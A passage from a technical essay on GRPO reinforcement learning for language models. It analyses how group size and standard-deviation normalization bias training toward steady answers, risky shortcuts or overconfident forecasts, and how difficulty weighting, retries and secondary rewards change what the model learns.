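The brackets are identical, so both methods raise the log-probability of the winner and lower that of the loser, with equal weight on each. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that the same structure extends to larger groups when rewards are right-or-wrong, by rewriting GRPO as a sum over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A group with three correct answers out of eight contains 15 such pairs, each with a weight of $0.484/15 \approx 0.032$.

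The factors in front of the brackets differ, so they lead to different behavior over a long run. DPO's factor $\sigma(-z)$ starts at 0.5, when $z=0$. It falls to 0.12 at $z=2$ and 0.02 at $z=4$, so a pair that the model already orders correctly soon has almost no effect. If the model has moved the wrong way, to $z=-2$, the factor is 0.88. GRPO's weight stays the same no matter how strongly the model already favors the winner.

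DPO can therefore recover the strength of a preference from labels that show only its direction. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer the first of two answers and 30 percent prefer the second. The average DPO loss is lowest where $\sigma(z)=0.7$, or $z\approx0.85$, and the updates cancel there. If a noisy judge decides GRPO's comparisons between the same two answers in the same 70:30 proportion, the first answer receives an average push of +0.4 until a KL penalty stops it or the second answer no longer appears in the samples.

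Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without the factor could make the model degenerate. GRPO also lacks the factor but trains stably in many runs, probably in large part because it samples fresh answers. Training on a fixed dataset makes the same rejected answers less likely on every pass, however improbable they have already become, whereas GRPO no longer trains on an answer once the model stops generating it.

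Fresh sampling also changes what the winning response is compared with. DPO's pairs come from an older model, ideally the reference model, so the winner only has to be better than what that model wrote, while in GRPO it has to be better than what the model writes now. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference between online and offline training, and they also note that GRPO uses clipped probability ratios in place of log-probabilities. Their analysis and their experiments with pairs use right-or-wrong rewards, and they leave continuous rewards to future work.

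GRPO can fairly be called an online relative of DPO, but "secretly DPO" goes too far, because GRPO lacks an essential part of DPO, the factor that determines when it stops. The comparison also doesn't settle how training on pairs behaves with graded rewards, where the win rate can conflict with the average reward. Three examples show how large this conflict can get.

### A steady answer against a variable one

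Suppose a model writes two kinds of essay, each half the time. The steady kind always scores 0.6. The variable kind has a 40 percent chance of scoring 1.0 and a 60 percent chance of scoring 0.5, so its average is $0.4\times1.0+0.6\times0.5=0.7$. A trainer who wants high average scores should prefer the variable kind.

In a group of two, a steady essay is paired with another steady one half the time, and they tie. It loses to a variable essay scoring 1.0 with probability $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ and beats one scoring 0.5 with probability $0.5\times0.6=0.3$, so its expected advantage is $0.3-0.2=+0.10$. Since the two kinds are equally common and advantages sum to zero, the variable kind gets −0.10. Training therefore moves the model toward the steady essays, even though their average score is lower.

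In a group of three, the steady essay has two rivals:

| Rivals' rewards | Chance | Steady essay's advantage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −0.141 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.30 | +0.71 | +0.212 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.04 | −1.41 | −0.057 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 | +1.41 | +0.127 |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.46 | −0.056 |

The contributions add up to about +0.09. Going through all the combinations in the same way for larger groups gives:

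| Group size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady essay, GRPO | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Steady essay, mean-centered | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.038 | −0.040 | −0.044 | −0.050 |

GRPO favors the steady essay in groups of up to four and the variable one in groups of five or more. Only the group size differs between the columns. Two trainers using the same reward would therefore push the model in opposite directions if one used groups of four and the other groups of eight. With mean-centering, the favored essay doesn't change with group size.

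The reversal happens because an excellent score is worth more in a large group. In a pair, a score of 1.0 beats everything except another 1.0, so its expected advantage is +0.8, close to the maximum of +1. In the large-group limit, the same score is worth $(1.0-0.65)/0.18\approx+1.94$, where 0.65 is the mean reward of the mix and 0.18 is its standard deviation. The penalty for a score of 0.5 hardly changes, from −0.70 to −0.83. An occasional excellent answer can therefore offset several slightly disappointing ones in larger groups.

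In groups of two, training favors steady essays whatever the starting mix. A steady essay's expected advantage is always 0.2 times the share of variable essays, so it stays positive until no variable essays are left. A model trained this way would stop producing its best essays as well as its weakest ones.

### Usually a little better, sometimes a disaster

In the second example, small groups favor the riskier of two behaviors. The safe behavior always earns 0.6. The risky one earns 0.7 in 95 percent of cases and −10 in the other 5 percent, like a coding agent that skips backups to save a little time and occasionally destroys a user's files. The average reward of the risky behavior is $0.95\times0.7-0.05\times10=0.165$, far below 0.6.

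When the two behaviors are paired, the risky one wins 95 times in 100, so its preference gap, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, is +0.90. If the model uses both equally often, half of all pairs match a behavior with itself and give it no advantage on average, so the risky behavior's expected advantage is +0.45. The mean-centered version gives it about −0.11.

A somewhat larger group makes this worse. In a group of eight, the risky behavior's expected advantage rises to about +0.70. About 82 percent of those groups contain no disaster, and in them normalization scales the lead of 0.1 up to a full-sized advantage. When a disaster does occur, its advantage can't fall below −2.65, the limit for groups of eight. In a group of 64, the size used in the first GRPO run, the risky behavior's expected advantage is still slightly positive, at about +0.08. It turns negative between 64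 and 100 rollouts and approaches −0.13 as the group grows.

The two examples show that training with small groups favors whatever behavior scores better most of the time. It gives too little weight to rare excellent results in the first example and to rare disasters in the second, so the bias isn't simply toward caution or recklessness.

The second example treats the risky behavior as a single option that the model either takes or doesn't. But updates act on whole texts, so answers that end in disaster lose probability. If those answers differ recognizably from the successful ones, the model can learn to take the shortcut only where it is safe. The calculation applies in full when the outcome depends on something the model can't know while writing, such as whether the user has another copy of the files.

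### Overconfident forecasts

Forecasting is the natural home of that kind of uncertainty. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and training rewards forecasts with the negative Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The expected penalties for forecasts of 70 and 90 percent are

$$0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\times0.1^2+0.3\times0.9^2=0.25$$

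The honest forecast does better because the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

In a contest, though, the forecast of 90 percent wins whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. A forecast of 99 percent beats the one of 90 percent just as often. Its expected penalty is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50 percent to every question. More generally, if the event has probability $q$ and a fraction $F$ of the model's forecasts lie below the forecast in question, its expected advantage in a pair is

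$$(2q-1)(2F-1)$$

apart from ties. Whenever $q$ is above one half, the highest forecast the model ever makes has the greatest expected advantage, and whenever $q$ is below one half, the lowest does.

Larger groups don't fix this. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and a group contains $k$ forecasts of 90 percent and $G-k$ forecasts of 70 percent. Each forecast of 90 percent gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ if the event happens and $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ if it doesn't. Because the event is more likely to happen than not, the overconfident forecast gains on average at every group size. Unlike the essays, the forecasts in a group all face the same outcome. The overconfident forecast earns 0.08 more than the honest one when the event happens and 0.32 less when it doesn't. These two gaps never occur in the same group, so dividing each group by its own standard deviation makes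 them equal in size. Mean-centering alone preserves the gaps, so the overconfident forecast does worse than the honest one on average: $0.7\times0.08-0.3\times0.32=-0.04$.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the group is very large, normalization makes training behave as though outcome $k$ had a probability proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$, where $q_k$ is its true probability and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the model's rewards when that outcome occurs. If forecasts cluster tightly around $x$, the Brier score gives spreads in the ratio $(1-x):x$ for the event happening and not happening. The distorted odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model already states. If the true probability is 70 percent and the forecasts cluster there, the model trains as if the probability were 84 percent. Once its forecasts reach 84 percent, it trains as if the probability were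 93 percent, and the forecasts keep moving toward certainty. The logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, has the same ratio of spreads and so pushes forecasts toward certainty in the same way.

The bias toward overconfidence begins earlier in smaller groups. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with a 70 percent chance. When the forecasts were spread evenly over the whole range, the normalized advantages were close to the true ones, and the bias appeared only after the forecasts had narrowed. In a group of two, the formula above shows the bias even when forecasts are spread evenly. A forecast of 99 percent has an expected advantage of about +0.4, compared with +0.16 for a forecast of 70 percent, the true probability.

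Bereket and Leskovec also tested this by training models. Their first experiment used a minimal "language model" that outputs a single token, a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. They made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own rate of yes answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed answer. After training with GRPO, the model forecast 0.99 in every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 in the rest.

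The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and results from a laboratory screen in which biologists had turned down the activity of about 2,000 genes one at a time. The model had to state the chance that disturbing a given gene strongly affects a given pattern of activity in the cell. It was trained with groups of four and tested on genes it had not seen.

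| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the event actually happened. The figure of 0.239 almost exactly matches the prediction from the contest argument. Rates drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1 have an average of 0.75, so a model that always answers 0.99 is off by 0.24 on average. Accuracy, which only checks whether the forecast falls on the right side of 50 percent, is the same for all four methods, so a trainer who watched only accuracy would not notice the problem. GRPO also did worse at ranking cases from less to more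 likely, scoring 0.69 on the gene task against 0.72 for the others, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

The second row differs from the first only in omitting the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison isolates the cause well. Removing the division closes nearly the whole gap, even with groups of four. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause on the synthetic task, where very tight and very loose limits gave the same result. They chose the test checkpoint by the validation reward of the other three methods and used the same one for GRPO, whose own validation reward had begun falling early. An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have been less overconfident, but the choice is reasonable because the aim was to see where GRPO's forecasts end up.

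Their training runs used only the logarithmic score. Ye and colleagues trained on both scores, using a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, that searches the news before forecasting real events from a prediction market. Whichever score it trained on, the normalized version got steadily worse on both, while its accuracy did not differ significantly. The scores worsened mainly because the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies less closely. The forecasts had become too extreme. Under their formula, when a question has more than two possible outcomes, normalization can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on the spreads.

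Some researchers who train forecasting models have therefore tried leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which also used groups of four, says that this normalization dampens large errors and encourages overconfidence, and tests a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. Ye and colleagues also use mean-centered advantages for their main results.

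### When winning and scoring coincide

All three examples need rewards with more than two values. If every reward is 0 or 1, the difference between two of them is already −1, 0 or +1, so taking its sign changes nothing. Suppose an answer or behavior earns the reward with probability $p_y$, and the model as a whole does so with success rate $p$. With independent rewards, its expected advantage in a pair is

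$$p_y(1-p)-(1-p_y)\,p = p_y-p$$

A behavior that succeeds 80 percent of the time ($p_y = 0.8$) in a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time ($p = 0.6$) wins 32 percent of its contests, loses 12 percent and ties the rest. Its win rate minus its loss rate is 0.20, which equals its lead in average reward. Its win probability, $p_y(1-p)$, rises with $p_y$, so for right-or-wrong rewards, ranking behaviors by wins gives the same order as ranking them by average reward. Wu and colleagues' result that a correct answer's average advantage is $1-p$ and a wrong one's is $-p$ is the special case where $p_y$ is 1 or 0.

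When a trainer turns a graded reward into a binary one, the pass mark determines whether training favors the steady or the variable essay. If the pass mark is 0.6, the steady kind passes every time and the variable kind 40 percent of the time. If it is 0.9, the steady kind never passes. The trainer therefore makes the choice openly by setting the mark, rather than leaving it to depend, unnoticed, on the group size.

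## Right-or-wrong rewards: which questions a small group teaches

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of two is enough to rank the answers to a single question correctly, but group size still affects how training effort is divided among questions the model almost never solves, those it solves half the time, and those it has nearly mastered. This division matters because the questions share the same parameters, so training on one can come at the expense of another.

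### The size of one update

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers to a question are correct, with at least one right and one wrong. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and any division by answer length, the update is

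$$\frac1G\left[k\sqrt{\tfrac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar s_+-(G-k)\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar s_-\right]=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The bracket on the right is the contrast between right and wrong answers, and the factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this factor would be the standard deviation squared, $k(G-k)/G^2$. Dividing once leaves the standard deviation as the multiplier of the update.

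In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.33 when one answer is correct and 0.50 when four are. If the contrast has the same length in both cases, the update from a single correct answer is about two thirds as strong as the update from an even split. With mean-centering alone, it is 44 percent as strong.

### From one group to an objective

The number of correct answers varies from draw to draw, so we need the average over $k$. The gradient of the success rate, $\nabla p$, equals $p$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over correct answers, and also $-(1-p)$ times its average over wrong answers. The contrast $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ therefore averages $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, whatever $k$ is. The expected update is $w_G(p)\,\nabla p$, where

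$$w_G(p)=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

This weight measures how much a small rise in the success rate on a question adds to the training objective when the model currently solves that question with probability $p$. If the weight is the same for every question, training optimizes the plain average success rate.

For groups of two or three, the weight $w(p)$ does not depend on $p$. A pair is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$ and has a multiplier of 1/2, so $w_2(p)=1$. A group of three is mixed with probability $3p(1-p)$ and has a multiplier of $\sqrt2/3$ whether one or two answers are correct, so $w_3(p)=\sqrt2$. This constant factor is equivalent to a change in the learning rate.

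Four is the smallest group size at which dividing by the standard deviation does more than scale all advantages by the same factor. The division enlarges advantages in a lopsided group by 15 percent more than those in an evenly split one, and lopsided groups come mostly from very hard and very easy questions. The weight on a question with success rate $p$ is $w_4(p)=\sqrt3-(2\sqrt3-3)\,p(1-p)$, which is 1.73 at the extremes and 1.62 at a success rate of one half.

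The table gives the weight of a hard question relative to a half-solved one. The same figures hold for easy questions, because swapping $p$ and $1-p$ doesn't change the formula.

| Group size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly unsolvable question | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 2.0 | unbounded |
| Question solved 5% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.29 |

As groups grow large, the weight approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Two papers from October 2025 identified this arcsine function as GRPO's objective, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* by Davis and Recht and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* by Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng. Under this objective, raising the success rate on one question from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as raising it on another from 50 to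 about 54 percent. When training uses groups of two, the same improvement counts as much as a rise from 50 to 51 percent.

Bay and Yearick treat the large-group update as the standard and calculate how much of it a finite group delivers. A group of eight answers delivers 93 percent on a question the model solves half the time, but only 54 percent on one it solves 5 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent takes 11 answers on the first question and 69 on the second. These figures are useful to someone who wants to optimize the arcsine objective. But a group of two already optimizes the average success rate in expectation, so for that goal more answers only reduce the noise.

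### Does GRPO favor hard questions or medium ones?

Liu and colleagues objected to the tilt toward the extremes when they dropped the division. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a seemingly opposite complaint, that questions of medium difficulty dominate. They add up the absolute advantages in a group and get $2G\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the group's share of correct answers. This total is largest when half the answers are correct.

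Both descriptions are accurate. Questions solved half the time produce the largest updates with or without the division, but in large groups the division reduces their lead. There, for a contrast of fixed length, a question solved 5 percent of the time gets 44 percent of the update that a question solved half the time gets, compared with 19 percent under mean-centering alone. With pairs, it gets 19 percent under either method.

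Bay and Yearick estimate the effect on Big-Math, a real dataset that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each of 215,608 problems in 64 attempts. Extreme problems, which the model solved less than 10 or more than 90 percent of the time, would receive 13.9 percent of the total update under mean-centering and 24.7 percent under GRPO with very large groups. The share for problems solved 40 to 60 percent of the time would fall from 22.8 to 17.5 percent. The shift is much smaller with groups of eight. In a simulation that started from the same problems, the extreme ones received 14.3 percent under mean-centering and 17.0 percent under GRPO.

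The simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-parameter model, so progress on one prompt could not affect another. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with mean-centering. Part of that gap may arise because GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces longer steps on every mixed group. In a language model, prompts share parameters, so gains on hard prompts could lower success rates on others.

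Researchers haven't settled whether a tilt toward the extremes is desirable. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. With a single question, the objectives are all equivalent, and a model flexible enough to solve every question reaches the same optimum under all of them. The choice matters when the model can't solve every question, or when training stops before it does. The curvature argument of Ge and colleagues supports the tilt as a way to learn faster, but it offers little basis for deciding which final balance between questions is best.

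In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, whether it was better to favor hard or easy questions depended on the test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with groups of eight, dividing the advantages by $\sqrt{\hat p}$ in one run to favor hard questions and by $\sqrt{1-\hat p}$ in another to favor easy ones. The hard-focused run did best on AIME 2025, a difficult competition. The easy-focused run was marginally ahead on two easier tests when the model had one attempt per question. It also learned faster at first, but the hard-focused run was stronger later, so they recommend shifting the emphasis from easy to hard questions during training.

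With pairs, this kind of reweighting can't favor some questions over others, because a mixed pair always has $\hat p=1/2$ and any multiplier computed from $\hat p$ is therefore a constant. This also applies to the general recipe of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, which targets a chosen objective $F(p)$ by multiplying GRPO's advantages by $F'(\hat p)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. A single pair can't show whether a question is hard or easy, so the trainer would have to store earlier results on that question or predict its difficulty some other way.

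Giving hard questions extra weight also gives lucky guesses extra weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) splits the success rate into successes from reasoning and successes from other routes, such as picking one of a few candidate answers. In a group of 16, a lone correct answer gets the maximum advantage of 3.87 even if the model guessed it. When guesses often succeed, much of the apparent progress on hard questions can come from learning to guess. In a group of two, a lucky guess gets no extra weight. Because the weight depends on a question's total success rate, it also does not protect a rare way of solving the question against a common one.

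### Silent groups

A group is silent, with every advantage at zero, when all its answers are right or all are wrong. This happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Group size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, if the model solves 5% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| Silent, if the model solves 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

Bay and Yearick calculate that 59 percent of Big-Math problems would give a silent group at a size of 4, 44 percent at 8, 32 percent at 16 and 17 percent at 64. To check the formula, they drew groups of the three smaller sizes from the recorded attempts and got 59, 43 and 30 percent. Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 percent of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2 percent. If its true success rates on those problems are 0 and 1, 11.2 percent of the collection would give silent groups at any size.

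The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails a question 64 times may still solve it with more attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sampled a small mathematics model on part of another training set. The model solved 26.5 percent of the questions on a single attempt, but 81.3 percent at least once in 256 attempts. Groups that teach the model nothing also become common again late in training, when it answers many questions correctly every time. At a checkpoint partway through training, 35.3 percent of groups of four were entirely correct, compared with 10.2 percent of groups of 256.

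Pairs have much worse figures than groups of eight partly because a group of eight uses four times as many answers. Suppose a trainer spends eight answers on a question that the model solves 5 percent of the time. As one group, they include both right and wrong answers, and so give a usable comparison, 33.7 percent of the time. Split into four pairs, they give at least one usable comparison 32.9 percent of the time. The two figures are close because correct answers are so rare here that one is almost always grouped with a wrong answer, even in a pair. Pairs waste more answers on medium questions, where half of the pairs give no usable comparison but almost every group of eight does.

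Wu and colleagues make a related argument about a whole training run. If two runs generate the same number of answers to a question, the one using pairs is at least as likely to find a correct answer as the one using larger groups, provided that the success rate never falls below its starting value. It may be more likely to, because the model improves between pairs. This guarantee doesn't apply to their main comparison, because the runs with pairs generated only an eighth as many answers as the runs with groups of 16.

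Silence does not by itself make training neglect hard questions relative to the plain success rate. The weight $w_G(p)$ averages over all groups and counts the silent ones as zero. With pairs, a question solved 5 percent of the time gives a usable comparison in 9.5 percent of draws, and a half-solved one in 50 percent. Those are exactly the frequencies that make the average update point toward a higher average success rate. The cost is wasted computing and a noisier gradient. (A secondary reward can still decide a group whose answers are tied on correctness.)

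### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that small groups systematically underestimate the advantages of answers to hard questions and overestimate those for easy ones. They define an answer's true advantage as its reward minus the model's real success rate, $r_i-p$. The mean-centered estimate, $r_i-\hat p$, uses the group's success rate instead, so its error is $p-\hat p$ for every answer in the group, right or wrong.

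Their theorem covers only mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. In these groups, the estimated advantage is too low on average when $p$ is below one half and too high when $p$ is above it. A mixed group from a hard question must contain at least one correct answer, so its mean reward tends to overstate the model's success rate, which lowers the estimate. For example, a correct answer to a question with a 5 percent success rate has a true advantage of 0.95, but the mean of a mixed pair is always 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. Yang and colleagues show that if success rates are spread evenly, the estimate is too low in more than 78 percent of mixed groups from questions with $p$ below 0.25, for every group size from two to eight.

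The bias disappears when the average includes the silent groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong. For the same question and groups of eight, all the answers are wrong in 66.3 percent of draws, so $\hat p=0$ and the error $p-\hat p$ is +0.05. Groups in which all eight answers are correct are too rare to matter. In the mixed groups $\hat p$ averages 0.149, so the error averages −0.099. Weighted by frequency, the two errors are $0.663\times0.05=0.033$ and $0.337\times(-0.099)=-0.033$, which cancel. The errors cancel at any group size because the average of $\hat p$ over all draws is $p$.

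What remains is the constant factor $(G-1)/G$ from using the plain group mean, a bias that *Le Critique* (2026) describes as not too problematic.

Yang and colleagues justify their restriction by pointing out that silent groups produce no update, so leaving them out doesn't change training. That is correct, but it doesn't show that hard questions get too little training. The direction of training depends on the size of the updates times how often they occur. For mean-centered advantages, this product is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times $\nabla p$ on every question. The first version of the abstract calls the estimator "inherently biased", while the conclusion of the revised version claims only a "conditional estimation bias" within groups that are not silent.

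The restriction does matter if a trainer uses the advantages of mixed groups one at a time, for instance to decide which stored answers to train on again. It also matters if the trainer guarantees every question one mixed group, but then the average update on a hard question is already too large if the goal is to raise the plain success rate. In groups of eight, a question solved 5 percent of the time produces a mixed group in about a third of draws. Only those groups contribute to the update, so their average update is about three times the average over all draws. Giving each question one mixed group therefore overweights the hard questions, and raising their advantages further would add to the imbalance.

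The proposed remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's success rate over recent batches. If a group's success rate $\hat p$ is below $C$, the method treats the question as hard. It then multiplies the advantages of correct answers by $e^{|\hat p-C|}$ and those of wrong answers by $e^{-|\hat p-C|}$. For an easy question it does the reverse. In both cases it also applies a constant scale factor. With $C=0.6$ and one correct answer out of eight, the correct answer's advantage grows by 61 percent and each wrong answer's shrinks by 38 percent, before the scale factor.

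The method was tested on three models, each trained with three group-relative algorithms. It raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 46.5 to 48.7 percent and the 8-billion-parameter model from 49.6 to 52.5 percent. The 4-billion-parameter model's gain on MATH500, one of the five tests, came from the hard problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

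These gains are good evidence that the reweighting helps in such settings, but weak evidence that a biased estimate was the problem. A method that gives more weight to successes on hard questions could help for the same reasons that the hard-focused run of Yu and colleagues did well on AIME. Replacing $C$ with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave averages between 47.8 and 48.1 percent, which preserved well over half of the gain. The method also does more than correct for difficulty. Because it multiplies the advantages of right and wrong answers by different factors, the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero.

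### Retrying a question or replacing it

To avoid filling a batch with groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, a trainer can keep sampling answers to the same question until they include both, or move on to other questions until the batch is full. Of these two methods, only the first changes the objective.

*DAPO* takes the second course, so each question still appears in the batch in proportion to its natural chance of giving a mixed group. The average update is larger than in GRPO without the filter because every place in the batch holds a mixed group, but every question's contribution grows by the same factor. The questions' relative weights are unchanged, since the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. Xiong and colleagues object that the filter biases training toward questions of medium difficulty. Those questions do fill most of the batch, but they have the same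 relative weight without the filter.

Retrying the same question gives every question one mixed group, however rare such groups are, so its weight becomes

$$\frac{w_G(p)}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

For pairs this is $1/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$, the derivative of $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training then pursues the log-odds of success. Here is how a question solved 5 percent of the time compares with a half-solved one under the two policies:

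| Group size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace silent groups with other questions | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.69 |
| Retry the same question | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

With replacement, small groups tilt less toward hard questions than larger groups do, but with retries they tilt more. The figure of 5.3 comes entirely from the extra sampling, because a mixed pair takes on average about 21 answers from the hard question and 4 from the half-solved one (21/4 ≈ 5.3). Per answer generated, pairs still weight both questions equally. Retrying needs a limit, because the trainer would otherwise sample forever on a question the model can't solve at all.

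Other stopping rules lead to other objectives. Davis and Recht show that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers appear, and training only on those, optimizes $\log p$, which favors hard questions but not easy ones. They also find that, in large groups, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes GRPO approximately optimize the log-odds, without any retries.

Readers can easily miss whether an experiment retries a prompt or replaces it. Bay and Yearick's simulation included an arm labeled DAPO, which learned fastest on the hardest quarter of the prompts, but it needed 3.5 times as much sampling. They describe redrawing silent groups from the same prompt, so the result seems to support retrying prompts rather than replacing them as *DAPO* does. Wu and colleagues followed *DAPO* when they added resampling to training on pairs. In a long run on a set of competition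 mathematics problems, pairs with resampling scored higher than ordinary groups of 16 and took less time.

### More answers for harder questions

Xiong and colleagues retry because they want the tilt toward hard questions. In the best-performing version of their method, the trainer keeps sampling answers to a question until it has enough right and enough wrong ones, or reaches a limit (32 in the experiments). It then picks four answers for the update, two right and two wrong where possible, but computes the baseline from everything it sampled, which makes the baseline far more accurate than one computed from four answers alone.

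The paper's stated aim is to maximize $\log p$, which gives a question a weight of $1/p$. Choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers already gives a hard question a weight of about $1/(2p)$, by the same calculation as before. The paper's text adds another factor of $1/\hat p$, though its pseudocode omits it. With that factor, the weight would be about $1/(2p^2)$, which favors hard questions much more strongly than maximizing $\log p$ does.

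On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this version scored 47.6 percent averaged over four mathematics test sets. GRPO scored 45.3 with groups of four and 47.3 with groups of 16, and *DAPO* scored 45.9. On three other models, this version beat groups of four by 1.1 to 1.3 points. Each training step took 2.8 times as long as with groups of four on the smallest model and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one. The comparison with groups of 16 is therefore more informative, and there this version reached about the same accuracy with fewer generated answers.

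Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, keep the total number of answers fixed but vary how many each question gets. When they sampled a 3-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems, more than 28 percent of the problems took at least eight attempts to produce a first correct answer. In their example, the model solves one question on the second attempt and another on the tenth. With two groups of eight, every answer to the second question would be wrong, so that question would provide no training signal. Groups of 4 and 12 would give both questions a mix of right and wrong answers.

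AdaRoll-GRPO decides after every answer which question to sample next. It keeps a probability distribution over each question's unknown success rate and updates it as results come in. The trainer chooses what to maximize, such as the number of questions with at least one correct answer or the smallest reward variance of any question in the batch. The best next question for every possible state can be computed in advance, so the method adds no optimization work during training. The AdaRoll-GRPO paper reports consistent improvements over GRPO with the same total number of answers.

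Because the allocation depends on the rewards seen so far, it acts as a limited form of retrying. A question whose first answers are all wrong can receive more attempts, and sampling can stop early for a question whose answers already include both right and wrong ones. Hard questions then appear in the update more often than they would with groups of equal size, so even with a fixed budget, the method changes which questions the model learns from as well as how many answers are wasted.

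## Minor preferences decide the ties

When the reward depends only on correctness, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives the model no learning signal. Many recipes add a small secondary reward for brevity or format, so the answers in such a group rarely tie. The secondary reward alone then determines which answers gain probability, and GRPO's normalization gives it as much influence as correctness has in other groups.

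### A hundredth of a point at full strength

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and brevity adds at most 0.01. If a group of two contains a short correct answer with a reward of 1.008 and a longer correct one with 1.002, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as if one had been right and the other wrong. Making the bonus ten times smaller would change little, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the difference back up.

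Brevity decides the update whenever all the answers are equally correct, which happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For a question that the model solves 90 percent of the time, the shares are:

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups decided by brevity | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the bonus has little effect. In a group of two, the advantages stay at +1 and −1. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so a bonus of 0.01 changes an advantage by about 0.03.

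The bonus also breaks ties between wrong answers. Both answers are wrong in 1 percent of pairs when the success rate is 90 percent, in nearly half when it is 30 percent, and in about nine in ten when it is 5 percent. In each of these pairs, the shorter or better-formatted answer gets +1, the same as a correct answer paired with a wrong one. On hard questions, training with small groups therefore teaches mostly brevity or neatness.

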